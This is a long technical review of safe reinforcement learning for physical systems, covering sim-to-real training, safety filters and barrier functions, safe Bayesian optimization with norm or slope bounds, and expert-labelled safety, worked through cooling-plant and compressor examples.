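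The simulated versions may also all share an error. In an example from the SPiDR paper, the first action sends the system permanently to either a state with a reward and a cost of 1 each per step or a state with neither. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and the one-step error is 0.02. In every simulated version, a bold action leads to the costly state with probability 0.52 and a cautious action with probability 0.50. In reality, the probabilities are 0.54 and 0.52. If the budget for expected discounted cost is 51.48, the bold action just meets it in simulation but exceeds it in reality, at 53.46. Training on any mixture of the versions will still select the bold action, although only the cautious one is safe.

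Widening the range of parameters doesn't necessarily help. As and colleagues used a simple model of a race car's motion to train a policy, then tested it in a more realistic simulator that included tyre forces. They varied the throttle parameter between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in stages to between 0.1 and 0.9, but the policy exceeded its safety budget with every range.

Their own algorithm, SPiDR, adds a penalty wherever the simulated versions disagree. At each step, several versions predict the next state from the same state and action, and the learner treats the cost as

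c + λv

where c is the ordinary cost, v is the variance of the predictions (summed over all state variables) and λ sets the degree of caution. For example, if four versions of the plant predict water temperatures of 7.1, 7.2, 7.2 and 7.3 °C, v is 0.005. If they predict 7.0, 7.5, 8.0 and 8.5 °C, v is about 0.31. With λ = 2, the extra cost is 0.01 in one case and 0.63 in the other, so the policy learns to avoid actions whose effects depend on unknown parameters. In tests on three simulated tasks, eight versions were enough to stay within budget, and the extra computing time was small.

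If the penalty in every state is at least as large as the harm the simulator's error could cause there, a policy that meets the budget with the penalty also meets it on the real system. The proof that disagreement between versions of the simulator can serve as this penalty assumes that the real system is close to the simulated mixture, and it leaves an error term for errors the versions share. When the simulator left out tyre forces in the race car test, SPiDR was still the only method that stayed within budget. One likely reason is that fast driving makes the versions disagree and makes tyre forces matter.

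### From the simulator to hardware

As and colleagues then tested their policies on a real remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. They trained each policy only in simulation, then gave it five trials on the car or ten on the robot. Domain randomization met the safety budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines, while SPiDR stayed within it on both. SPiDR also earned more reward on the car, where the less cautious policies often drove past the target.

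As and colleagues also tried lowering the budget during training. Even with a budget of zero, the policies exceeded the true budget on the real car, partly because the solver failed to find a policy with zero cost. RAMU, a rival method designed to tolerate errors in the simulator, followed commands on the Go1 in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR never fell. They note that RAMU trained on a single version of the simulator and might do better with domain randomization.

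This is good evidence that a policy can learn without real data and still be safe on its first real run. But the safety limit on the Go1 was mild, because a step counted as a violation whenever a joint entered the outer quarter of its range. Five or ten trials can also measure an average cost but give little information about rare accidents.

As and colleagues also use the real trials to choose λ. They first measure the typical size of v in simulation and pick values of λ that make the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then run the policy with the largest λ on the real machine, and lower λ step by step until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first run is safe if the first λ is large enough, and someone has to judge that from how good they think the simulator is. Each later run gives up some of the safety margin for better performance.

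This calibration uses a modest number of queries to the real system. The car experiment compared five values of λ, including zero, with five separately trained policies for each, which comes to 125 runs if every policy had its five trials. The paper also describes an earlier method by Kaushik and colleagues that trains a collection of different policies in simulation and uses data from the real robot to select a safe one that performs well.

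### Asking a digital twin before every action

A simulator can also help after training, if it is fast enough to run before every action. *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2021) introduced the *implicit safe set algorithm* for this purpose. The algorithm needs a black-box dynamics function, which is any program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, such as a neural network or a *digital twin* (a detailed simulator of one particular machine).

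The algorithm scores each state with a safety index. In its simplest form, for a robot that must not hit obstacles, the index is

φ = σ + d_min − d + kv

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest distance allowed, v is now the speed of approach, and σ and k are positive constants. A state is acceptable if φ is zero or less. With d_min = 1 metre, σ = 0.1 and k = 0.5, a robot 2 metres away that approaches at 1 metre per second has an index of −0.4. At 3 metres per second, the index is 0.6, so the algorithm intervenes although the robot is still 2 metres away.

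When the policy proposes an action, the algorithm does the following:

1. It simulates the action. If φ ends up at zero or below, or φ was already positive and doesn't rise, the robot carries out the action.
2. Otherwise, it picks several random directions in the space of possible actions and moves outward along each, doubling the step every time, until the simulated result is acceptable.
3. It repeatedly halves the interval between the last unacceptable action and the first acceptable one, which locates the boundary between them.
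4. The robot carries out the acceptable action closest to the original proposal.

If no direction leads to an acceptable action, the algorithm searches a grid of all possible actions.

In eight tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark, the algorithm had no violations, even during training, and earned on average 95% of the reward of other safe learning methods. Simulating the candidate actions took 98% of its computing time. With three search directions instead of ten, it ran about three times as fast but earned 26% less reward.

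The digital twin in these tests was perfect because the same physics program simulated both the twin and the "real" robot. The zero violations therefore show that the search works, but not how well it works with a sim-to-real gap. Zhao and colleagues leave errors in a learned model to future work. The proof also assumes that the system has no randomness and that at most one obstacle is critical at a time.

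The original proof also assumed that almost no time passes between decisions. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) shows in a small example that an action can be safe for an instant but unsafe by the next decision, and adds a larger margin to cover the interval.

The same search would be impractical on the real system. Suppose the first step has length 0.1 and the boundary is 1 unit away in every direction. The search tries distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5, then halves the interval seven times to locate the boundary to within 0.01. That makes 11 probes per direction, or 110 for ten directions. At one action every five minutes, probing the cooling plant would take more than nine hours for a single decision.

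Running the search on the plant would also give a useless answer, because the plant, unlike the simulator, can't return to its earlier state between probes. Worse, the search has to try actions on both sides of the boundary to find it. The probes at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 are all unsafe, so searching ten directions takes at least 30 unsafe actions to find one safe action.

### Who checks the simulator?

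The owner of a plant can object that comparing the simulator with the real plant takes real queries. If the comparison had to cover every action in every state, the owner would still have to fill in the original table, including the dangerous entries.

A good simulator needs far fewer measurements than that, because most of it comes from the laws of physics. The engineer only has to measure a limited set of parameters, such as the resistance of the pipes and the efficiency of each chiller, and these measurements improve the predictions in every state. The comparison can also focus on the states the chosen policy visits. Once the simulator is good enough, the owner can use it to train many policies for different tasks.

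The sources used the following amounts of data:

| Method | Data from the real system or its stand-in | Hardware test |
|---|---|---|
| SafePen, building | 288 measurements to start, then 240 more | No |
| SMBPO | 10% of each training batch, with a refit every 250 steps | No |
| SPiDR, race car | None for training, five trials per policy | Yes |
| SPiDR, Go1 | None for training, ten trials per policy | Yes |
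| Implicit safe set algorithm | None, because the simulator was exact | No |

The zeros don't include whatever data the simulators' developers needed to get the physics right. For a popular robot, other people have already done much of this work. The owner of an unusual plant has to pay for it, and simulating patients can require a clinical trial. The developers of a well-known type 1 diabetes simulator, cited by As and colleagues, compared its glucose curves with those from such a trial.

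Simulation saves the most queries when the physics is well understood and a policy needs a lot of practice. At 60 decisions a second, 200 million steps would take a real walking robot 39 days of continuous operation, not counting repairs after falls. Ten trials per policy take very little time by comparison.

Practising in a simulator saves much less time on the real system when the danger comes from something the simulator omits. If nobody knows that the valve can stick, the plant has to run for about 30,000 minutes, or three weeks, for the fault to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. An engineer who already knows about the fault can add it to the simulator, where the policy can practise with a stuck valve as often as needed.

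## Correcting unsafe actions as they are about to be taken

To stay safe, it may be enough to know which actions lead back inside when the system is near the edge of the safe region. This requires less knowledge than a full model, which predicts what every action does in every state. For example, the operator of a cooling plant can know that more cooling will usually bring the water temperature back down without knowing why the water is warming.

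Many safety filters build on this idea. The implicit safe set algorithm and SOOPER's handover to its starting policy are both safety filters. If a filter can work with little knowledge of the system, any learning algorithm can run behind it, and the many queries the algorithm still needs become much less dangerous.

### What a filter checks

Many filters describe the system by its rate of change:

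ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state, ẋ is how fast it changes, and u is now the action. The *drift*, f, is what the system does by itself, such as the water warming on a hot day, and g is the effect of the action.

A *barrier function*, h, measures the safety margin. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual condition, which in its simplest form is

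rate of change of h ≥ −a h

where a is a positive constant. Suppose the water is too warm above 9 °C, h is 9 minus the temperature, and a is 0.1 per minute. The water may then warm by 0.1 °C per minute at 8.0 °C, by 0.01 °C per minute at 8.9 °C, and not at all at 9.0 °C. If a proposed action breaks the condition, the filter picks the closest action that meets it.

It is hard to find a barrier function for which such an action always exists. For example, at 8.9 °C on a very hot day, the chillers may be too weak to slow the warming enough, so the filter should have intervened earlier. Yun and colleagues note that barrier functions become much harder to build and check as the number of state variables grows, and that the resulting functions are often too cautious.

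A *predictive safety filter* instead looks for a rescue plan, similar to the return plans in Koller and colleagues' controller. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard version, which chooses the rescue plan of N actions whose first action is closest to the one the policy proposed.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, also covers *reachability filters*, which rely on calculating in advance the largest region where the system can stay safe forever. The exact calculation is practical only for systems with up to about six continuous state variables. For systems with a finite number of states, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, use a *shield*, which checks every state that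 could follow the proposed action.

| Filter | Check at each step | Replacement action | Model needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | Does the margin shrink slowly enough? | The closest action that passes | The drift and the effect of actions |
| Predictive filter | Does a plan exist that ends somewhere safe? | The first step of that plan, or the next step of an earlier one | Accurate predictions over the whole plan |
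| Reachability filter | Does the system stay in the largest safe region? | A fallback policy's action | A model or simulator for the prior calculation |
| Shield | Are all possible next states safe? | A fallback controller's action | A list of all possible transitions |

All four still need a model, and for an unfamiliar system somebody has to pay for it in queries.

### Two readings instead of a model

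Ray and colleagues asked how little a controller can know and still avoid every violation. They assume that the drift is completely unknown.

Suppose the state is exactly at the edge of the safe region and the controller has only the current reading. For any action it picks, some possible drift would overpower the action and push the system out. A single reading can't rule out that drift, so no rule based on one reading can guarantee zero violations, even with perfect knowledge of g.

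With a second reading from a moment earlier, the controller can calculate the current speed, v = f(x) + g(x)u_last, where u_last is the last action. This speed already includes f(x), so the controller doesn't have to work out the drift separately. A new action u changes the speed by g(x)(u − u_last), so the controller only has to choose a u that turns the system back. Ray and colleagues prove that a history of any nonzero length is enough, provided the controller has partial knowledge of g.

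In their one-dimensional test, the system is ẋ = 1.5x + u, and x must stay between −0.2 and 0.2. The policy's action is −x, which is too weak to stop the drift. From 0.1999, the state would leave the safe region after about a thousandth of a second. The barrier function is h = 1 − 25x², and the filter takes over when h is 0.001 or less. The correction works as follows:

1. **Check the margin.** At x = 0.1999, h is 0.00099975, so the filter takes over.
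2. **Measure the speed.** With the last action at −0.1999, the readings show that x is growing at 0.09995 per second.
3. **Correct the action.** The new action is u_last − kv/ĝ, where k is a gain and ĝ is the estimate of g. With k = 4 and ĝ = 1, this is −0.1999 − 0.3998 = −0.5997.
4. **Observe the result.** The speed becomes −0.29985, so x moves inward three times as fast as it was moving outward.

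The filter never used 1.5. Once h is above the threshold, the policy resumes control and pushes the state outward again, so the state hovers near the edge.

The gain has to be large enough for the weakest possible effect of the action. In this example, it must satisfy

k > (1 + η/r) / m

where r is how fast h is falling, η is how fast the user wants it to recover, and m is the lowest possible ratio of g to its estimate. Here r is about 1 per second. With η = 1 and g known exactly, k must exceed 2, which changes the action by about 0.2. If g could be as low as a fifth of the estimate, k must exceed 10, and the action changes by about 1.0. If g then turns out to be five times the estimate, the speed jumps from 0.1 outward to 4.9 inward. Poor knowledge of g therefore costs violent corrections instead of extra queries.

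With more state variables, the rule splits the slope of h into the directions in which the actions push the state. It then chooses a correction that works for every strength within the known range. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The controller knows the directions in which the actions push the state, and it knows their strengths to within fixed factors.
- The actions can push the state in every direction, which takes at least as many independent actions as state variables.
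- The controller reads and acts in continuous time, without noise or random disturbances.
- The actuators can deliver any correction, however large.
- Somebody has supplied a suitable barrier function.

Many machines do not meet the second assumption. A car's brakes change its speed at once but its position only later, so a filter that waits until the car reaches a wall acts too late. Luo and colleagues' chiller controller also fails to meet it, because it has only 12 settings for 50 measurements.

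Continuous time also matters, because if the controller in the example read the state every hundredth of a second, the system would leave the safe region before the second reading. More frequent readings increase the effect of noise. An error of 0.0001 in x over a thousandth of a second gives an error of 0.1 in the estimated speed, as large as the speed itself. Ray and colleagues leave discrete time and noise to future work.

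In the one-dimensional simulation, their rule kept the system safe from the start, while five adaptive controllers first had to collect enough data to do so. They also used the rule while a policy learned to steer a simulated vehicle through a right turn, and they report no violations. The policy still needed around 400 episodes, about as many as the same learning algorithm needed without the rule. The rule therefore lowered p, the chance of harm per query, but not n, the number of queries.

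The vehicle test is hard to interpret, however. According to the listed settings, the barrier function can never exceed 200, but the filter takes over whenever the function's value is 500 or below. If those settings are correct, the learned policy would never have controlled the vehicle.

### Learning the filter from data

The algorithm Dyna-SAuR learns the filter as well as the policy, so nobody has to design a barrier function. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, start with some recorded data and a definition of failure, such as a robot falling over. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

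1. **Fit.** It trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict the system's response.
2. **Train the filter.** Inside this model, the filter learns to avoid both failures and states where the predictions are too uncertain. It earns 1 for every good step and −100 for leaving the permitted region.
3. **Train the policy.** The policy learns from the model and from the real system, with the filter correcting its actions in both.
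4. **Expand.** The new data make the model reliable in more states, so the next filter can allow more.

For a cart that moves left or right, the filter outputs a number z between −1 and 1. The sign of z gives the favoured direction, and its size determines how strict the filter is. For positive z, the force must be at least 2z − 1 on a scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). With z = 0.7, the cart must push right with a force of at least 0.4. With z = 0.1, the filter forbids only left pushes stronger than 0.8. A small penalty on the size of z discourages needless restrictions.

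Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. In the first, which had four state variables and one action, a cart had to reach a goal without dropping its pole. In the second, which had 17 state variables and six actions, a two-legged walker had to walk fast without falling. Dyna-SAuR reduced failures by a factor of at least 100 compared with three other methods. On the cart task, it failed at most once per run and earned more reward than any other safe method. On the walker task, it matched the reward of the best other safe method.

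These counts exclude the initial data collection, which took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker. At the chiller controller's rate of 300 samples a day, that would take 100 days for the cart and 37 years for the walker. A stabilizing controller produced the data, but the researchers added noise to its actions and replaced every second one with a random action. The walker's controller was a partly trained reinforcement learning policy. Dyna-SAuR makes later learning much safer, but collecting the walker's initial 4 million steps on a real robot would be hard to justify.

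X-MPSC, a predictive filter from Gronauer and colleagues, starts from less risky data, the logs of a controller that performs poorly but is safe. It trains an ensemble of neural networks on these logs and surrounds each network's predicted path with a tube that allows for errors. An action passes if all the tubes stay within the limits and end in a safe region. X-MPSC had far fewer violations than comparable learning methods, but it reached zero only when the researchers added a rough prior model of the system. This is consistent with the earlier problem that safe logs contain little data from near the limits, where a filter has to make its decisions.

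*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter, BRSL, that needs much less data. It uses 500 recorded steps of random actions, or 50 seconds at ten steps a second, to calculate a *reachable set* for each planned step, which contains every position the robot could be in at that step. If a set overlaps an obstacle, the filter adjusts the plan. If it can't find a safe plan in time, the robot continues with its previous safe plan, which ends in a stop.

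In simulation, BRSL had no collisions on any of four robots. Without a filter, a wheeled robot crashed in 48% of runs, a four-rotor drone in 59% and a six-rotor drone in wind in 63%. BRSL also reached the goal more often than the other methods on the first two robots, though the wheeled robot did so in only 57% of runs.

Selim and colleagues recorded the random actions in an empty space, where they were harmless. They assume that a robot moves the same way everywhere, so the data also apply next to a wall. A chiller plant has no equivalent of an empty room, because the danger comes from its own temperatures. The guarantee also requires bounded noise, accurate sensing of obstacles, a robot that can brake to a stop, and a limit on how sharply its response changes between similar states. Selim and colleagues estimate that limit from the data, and the number of samples needed grows quickly with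 the number of state variables. They chose 500 steps because that worked in their tests, not because a proof required it.

Yun and colleagues (June 2026) avoid these data requirements by assuming that the system's equations are known exactly and contain no randomness. An engineer first certifies a small region around a stable state, together with a simple controller that keeps the system there. A backup policy then learns to reach this region quickly and safely. At each step, the filter simulates the backup policy from the present state and allows only actions after which the policy can still reach the region safely. The backup policy needs no proof of its own, because the filter checks its simulated path every time.

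The method was safe in all 10,000 test episodes on each of two tasks, steering a simple vehicle and flying a drone through a loop under a height limit. The drone had ten state variables, a large number for a method with a safety proof. The "provably safe" in the title applies to the equations used to model each system, and the tests used the same equations. The owner of a real plant would still have to show that the equations describe the plant well enough.

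### Does a filter spoil learning?

A filter that always sets the chiller to 7.0 °C would be perfectly safe but useless, because the policy could never discover any savings. Jin and colleagues add that a shield stepping in only at the last moment can make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck before it reaches its goal. Their shield looks several steps ahead. If the policy is heading for an unsafe action, the program simulates other routes with the shield active and picks a better one. On small grid mazes, even a short look ahead could be enough to find the best path, but the method requires an existing safety model and fallback controller.

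In a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Oh and colleagues prove that a filter doesn't have to reduce final performance. They consider a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest region in which it can stay safe forever. The policy trains and later runs with this same filter.

The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. If the policy proposes an unsafe action, the filter replaces it and the policy is trained on the result. Learning is therefore an ordinary problem without constraints, and any algorithm that converges on such problems also converges here. The filter never changes a safe action, so the best safe policy is still available. A policy within ε of the best in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best safe policy.

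They tested this with a simulated car on two tasks, with five random seeds each. One filter simulated the car's path before each action and checked that the car could still come to a stop. With this filter, the car had no violations during training. The other filter needed less computation because it relied on a neural network's estimate of safety. With it, the car had some violations, but fewer than with two methods that had no filter. With either filter, the final reward was at least as high as without one.

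On one task, the car earned more reward by driving fast around a circle close to a wall. The path-simulating filter made learning substantially faster, because the car spent no time on crashes. A filter can therefore reduce n as well as p when the actions that earn the most reward are dangerous. On the other task, reaching a goal among pillars, the car often had a clear route anyway, and the filter made little difference to the speed of learning.

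These results don't include the resources the filters require. Oh and colleagues trained both filters in a simulator beforehand, and the better one also needs to use a simulator before every action. The theorem is about eventual performance and doesn't bound the number of queries needed for learning.

The theorem also requires a region in which failure is impossible, not just unlikely. If a valve in the cooling plant can stick at any minute and no action can then keep the water cool, there is no such region and the theorem doesn't apply.

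Real filters are imperfect, and Yun and colleagues measured how this affects performance. On the drone task, a hand-designed backup policy could rescue the drone from 60% of the relevant states, compared with 84% for a learned one. Both filters kept the drone safe in every episode, but the typical position error was 1.34 metres with the hand-designed backup and 0.59 metres with the learned one. The drone also stayed safe when the filter was added only after training, but it followed the loop 41% to 45% less accurately than when the policy had trained with the filter.

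## What must be known before the first query

Every approach so far saves queries by assuming something about the real system. An owner who cannot accept even one accident has to make such an assumption, as the example of two hypothetical cooling plants shows.

Plants A and B respond identically to every chiller setting up to 7.5 °C. At 8.0 °C, plant A saves a lot of electricity and plant B's compressor breaks. The owner has one of these plants but doesn't know which. However much data the learner collects at or below 7.5 °C, it can't tell the plants apart, so it has to behave the same way on both. If it would try 8.0 °C on plant A with probability q, it would break plant B's compressor with the same probability. If it never tries 8.0 °C, it gives up plant A's savings.

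More queries don't help. In the lower bound by Vaswani and colleagues, the hard systems also differ in a single probability, but the learner can tell them apart by testing the suspicious action often enough. Here, testing that action can cause the very accident the learner must avoid. Vignola and colleagues therefore call safety without prior knowledge generally ill-posed, and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) states that no algorithm can succeed without additional assumptions. The argument applies only where even one harmful action is unacceptable. If 8.0 °C caused only six warm minutes, the owner could test it.

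### What each approach assumes

| Approach | What the owner must supply | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring everything first | A full list of states and actions, a place to try them all, and the margin ζ for strict feasibility | Extra queries can estimate ζ |
| Exploring outward | A safe starting policy and a limit on how sharply the system's response can change | Past records can support the policy. Measurements can refute the limit but can't confirm it |
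| Learning from records | Logs that cover the new policy's actions, from a plant that still behaves the same way | Count the entries, and compare old data with recent data |
| Practising in a simulator | A limit on the sim-to-real gap | Compare predictions with real measurements in the states the policy will visit |
| Correcting actions from two readings | The directions in which actions push the state, their rough strength, and a barrier function | Try small actions well inside the safe region |
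| Asking an expert | A safe policy and a family of safety rules that includes the true one | A label that no rule fits refutes the family. Agreement doesn't prove it |

Most of these checks can show that an assumption is wrong but can't confirm that it is right. The main exception is log coverage, because the owner can count the entries without querying the plant.

The assumptions also overlap. Vignola and colleagues let the starting model come from old data or a simulator, and their bound B limits how far the real system may differ from it. An owner who explores outward from a simulator's policy therefore needs to know the size of the sim-to-real gap, as does one who trains entirely in simulation.

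### The norm bound

B is an upper bound on the *norm* of the unknown function, a single number that measures how large and uneven the function is under the chosen kernel. Suppose the kernel gives settings 0.3 °C apart a correlation of 0.9. A function that equals 1 at both 7.0 and 7.3 °C then has a norm of at least 1.03, while a function that falls from 1 at 7.0 °C to 0 at 7.3 °C has a norm of at least 2.29.

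Measurements can only give a lower limit on the norm. An owner can calculate the norm of the smoothest curve through the data, but the true function may differ from that curve between the measured points. With the most common smooth kernel, a function that equals 1 at 7.0 and 7.3 °C but dips to 0 halfway between them has a norm of at least 27.6. An owner who has measured only at those two temperatures would calculate 1.03. More measurements may raise that figure, but no finite number of them can rule out a further increase.

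The difference matters because the confidence band widens as B increases. In the earlier example, B = 2 gave a band of 7.4 standard deviations on either side of the prediction. With B = 27.6, the band would extend 33 standard deviations each way.

The RKHS norm also depends on the kernel. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists norms of 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7 for the same sine wave under three related kernels. An engineer may know how fast a chiller can warm up, but no standard engineering knowledge translates into such a norm.

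*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when the bound is wrong. Safe Bayesian optimization tunes a few settings of a controller, and each query tests one combination. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from a safe setting and uses a Gaussian process to decide which other settings it may try. According to Fiedler's team, every implementation they knew of replaced the theoretical band with a convenient one, often two standard deviations on either side, so the guarantee no longer holds. Berkenkamp did the same with his pendulum controller.

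Each version of the algorithm ran 10,000 times on each of 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10, with 20 trials per run. The versions with a norm bound were meant to make an unsafe trial in at most 1% of runs.

| Basis for safety | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Share of best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band fixed at 2 standard deviations | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
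| Norm bound of 2.5, too low | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| Norm bound of 10, correct | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Norm bound of 20, too high | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Slope limit (LoSBO) | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 91% |

With the bound of 2.5, the average across functions looks acceptable, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and an owner with only one plant can't rely on an average. Guessing high doesn't solve the problem, because with a bound of twice the true norm, the algorithm was so cautious that two thirds of the runs never started.

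The kernel's length scale, the distance over which values stay correlated, can cause the same trouble. When the algorithm assumed a length scale four times too long, 12.57% of all runs were unsafe. (The paper gives 943 unsafe runs out of 10,000 for the worst function, which can't be right alongside that average, but both figures are far above 1%.)

### A slope limit instead

Fiedler's team proposed LoSBO, an algorithm that bases safety on two numbers an engineer is more likely to know: L, the steepest possible slope of the function, and E, the largest possible measurement error. For the plant's warm minutes, a new setting x is safe if

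y + E + L|x − x₀| ≤ d

where y is the measured cost at an earlier setting x₀ and d is the budget. Suppose the plant had 3 warm minutes at 7.0 °C, the reading is off by at most 0.5, and one degree can add at most 4 minutes. With a budget of 5, the learner may go up to 7.375 °C. The proof takes one line, because the true cost at 7.0 °C is at most 3.5 and can rise by only 1.5 on the way. If both limits are right, the result is certain, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee holds only with high probability.

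LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose among the safe settings, but a badly chosen model can now only waste trials. There is no proof that LoSBO will explore well, and its inventors suspect that it could explore poorly in unusual cases.

The method's excellent results in the table depend on a slope limit, L, that Fiedler and colleagues set by measuring each function's steepest slope on a fine grid and adding 10%. Nobody can do that on a real plant, because the grid includes the unsafe settings. The test shows that a correct slope limit is more useful than a correct norm bound, but not that the limit is easy to find. A finite set of measurements can miss a steep stretch just as it can miss a dip. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also notes that determining the limit is not trivial in practice.

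Fiedler and colleagues answer that the slope can come from physics or a detailed simulator. That is reasonable for a chiller, whose water can only warm as fast as the building heats it, but much less convincing for a patient's response to a drug. The limit on measurement error is also demanding, since one heat wave can add more warm minutes than any change of setting.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, replied that slopes are about as hard to estimate as norms, and developed a way to estimate the norm during learning. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data so far and uses a value near the top of their norms as its estimate. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low twice. The algorithm also tuned two settings of a real balancing pendulum in 30 trials, none of them unsafe.

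They also noticed that the steepest behaviour tends to lie in the unsafe region. If a system multiplies its error by 0.9999 at each step, the error shrinks towards zero, but at 1.0001 it grows without limit. A bound for the whole range of settings is therefore needlessly strict in the safe region, so their algorithm also estimates norms for small neighbourhoods.

The proof assumes that the real function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms, which Tokmak and colleagues concede is a prior belief about the function. The 200 test functions came from a similar random procedure, so the test couldn't show what happens when that belief is wrong. Their settings also allowed a 10% chance that the estimate was too low, which is a high risk for a turbine.

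A later paper, *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026), drops the norm. Instead, the user chooses a random model of the function, which may include sudden jumps, and the algorithm draws many functions from it. Again, the guarantee depends on how well the model fits the real function.

Wenzel and colleagues come closest to measuring the norm. They calculate the norm of the smoothest curve on finer and finer grids, then extend the trend to an infinitely fine grid. They state that their upper estimate was never too low on functions with a known norm, though one of the 16 values they list is too low by 0.00007, which would hardly matter. More importantly, the method needs exact, safe measurements over the whole range, with up to 6,561 points for two inputs. It suits a function that a computer can evaluate, such as a complicated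 controller that someone wants to replace with a faster copy. On an unfamiliar plant, the owner would need to know which settings are safe before taking the measurements.

Other recent work still assumes that the norm is known, including the 2025 paper *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* and work by Vignola and colleagues.

### Paying to find the margin

The strict bound of Vaswani and colleagues depends on ζ, the margin by which the safest policy stays within the budget. An owner who doesn't know ζ can't calculate the number of queries in advance. The learner can estimate ζ to within a factor of 2, but this takes about

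SA / ((1−γ)³ζ²)

additional queries. This is the relaxed bound with ζ in place of ε, which makes sense because the learner has to measure costs about as finely as the margin it is trying to detect.

For the small plant with 100 states and five actions, γ = 0.9 and ζ = 1, the formula gives 500,000 queries, or 347 days at one a minute. With ζ = 0.1, it gives 50 million, or 95 years. Each figure is 0.25% of the queries that the strict guarantee needs anyway, which total 200 million for ζ = 1 and 20 billion for ζ = 0.1. But both far exceed the total for a method intended to need only a few hundred trials. The estimate also requires trying every action in every state, so the learner takes the dangerous actions before it has an estimate of how much room the budget leaves.

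### Safe regions with a gap between them

Even with correct bounds, SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the best setting it can reach by safe steps. In the earlier compressor example, this excludes the best speed, 80% of full speed, because reaching it would mean crossing the dangerous band between 60% and 70%.

Suppose vibration must stay below 7 millimetres per second, readings are off by at most 0.5, and changing the speed by one percentage point can change the vibration by at most 1. From a speed with a measured vibration of 4, the learner may move up by 2.5 points. As the measured vibration rises towards 6.5, the permitted step shrinks to zero. Even a reading of 0 would allow a step of only 6.5 points, which is too short to cross the 10-point dangerous band. Repeating the measurements at 50% or 59%, however many times, wouldn't change that, because another compressor could behave identically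 up to 60% and also be dangerous at 80%.

Fiedler and colleagues chose each starting point in their tests from the unbroken safe interval that contained the best setting, so their results don't show how often a gap between safe intervals would stop a learner.

Getting past a range of unsafe speeds to safe ones beyond it requires knowledge that doesn't come from querying the machine. An engineer can calculate the speeds at which the machine resonates, or the owner can supply a second starting policy that runs beyond the unsafe range. A backup controller may also help if harm takes time to develop. If the owner already knows that strong vibration takes ten seconds to damage the compressor, and a sensor can stop the machine in one second, the owner can try 80% speed directly.

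### Asking an expert

A person who understands the system can also judge an action that nobody has tried. If an engineer recognizes the compressor as a type that fails at 8.0 °C, the owner can tell that the plant is plant B without breaking anything.

Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, built an algorithm called SABRE around such judgements. The expert labels a state-action pair as safe or unsafe, between episodes, and only for states the system has already visited. The action can be one that the learner has never taken. The owner also supplies a policy that always acts safely and a family of possible safety rules, such as "safe below some temperature". SABRE then works as follows:

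1. **Keep the possible rules.** It discards every rule that contradicts a label.
2. **Restrict the policies.** It allows only policies that are safe under all the remaining rules, plus the known safe policy.
3. **Look for disagreement.** Among these, it finds a policy that often reaches states where the remaining rules disagree about some action, and runs it.
4. **Ask.** The expert labels the disputed actions in the states it visited.
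5. **Earn reward.** After repeating these steps many times, it looks for the allowed policy with the highest reward.

If 7.3 °C is labeled safe and 8.5 °C unsafe, the rules that fit these labels differ only on settings in between, so SABRE doesn't query 7.1 °C. It updates the set of allowed policies H times, once for each step of an episode, because each update can make safe actions available one step later.

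If the labels and assumptions are right, SABRE never takes an unsafe action, and with high probability its final policy is close to the best among all policies that take only safe actions. Those policies include ones across a gap, if the learner can jump over it with a single action. For example, an engineer can label "go straight to 80%" as safe while the compressor is still at 50%.

As ε shrinks, the number of labels grows much more slowly than the number of episodes. Exploring for safety takes H⁴/ε episodes but only AH² ln(1/ε) labels, leaving out constants, most logarithms and several measures of complexity. With H = 10 steps, A = 5 actions and ε = 0.5, that is 20,000 episodes and about 350 labels. With ε = 0.005, it is 2 million episodes and about 2,650 labels.

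At three minutes per label and $100 an hour, 350 labels would cost about $1,750. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, 10,000 unprotected queries caused an expected $50,000 of damage to compressors. The labels are therefore well worth paying for if the expert is reliable.

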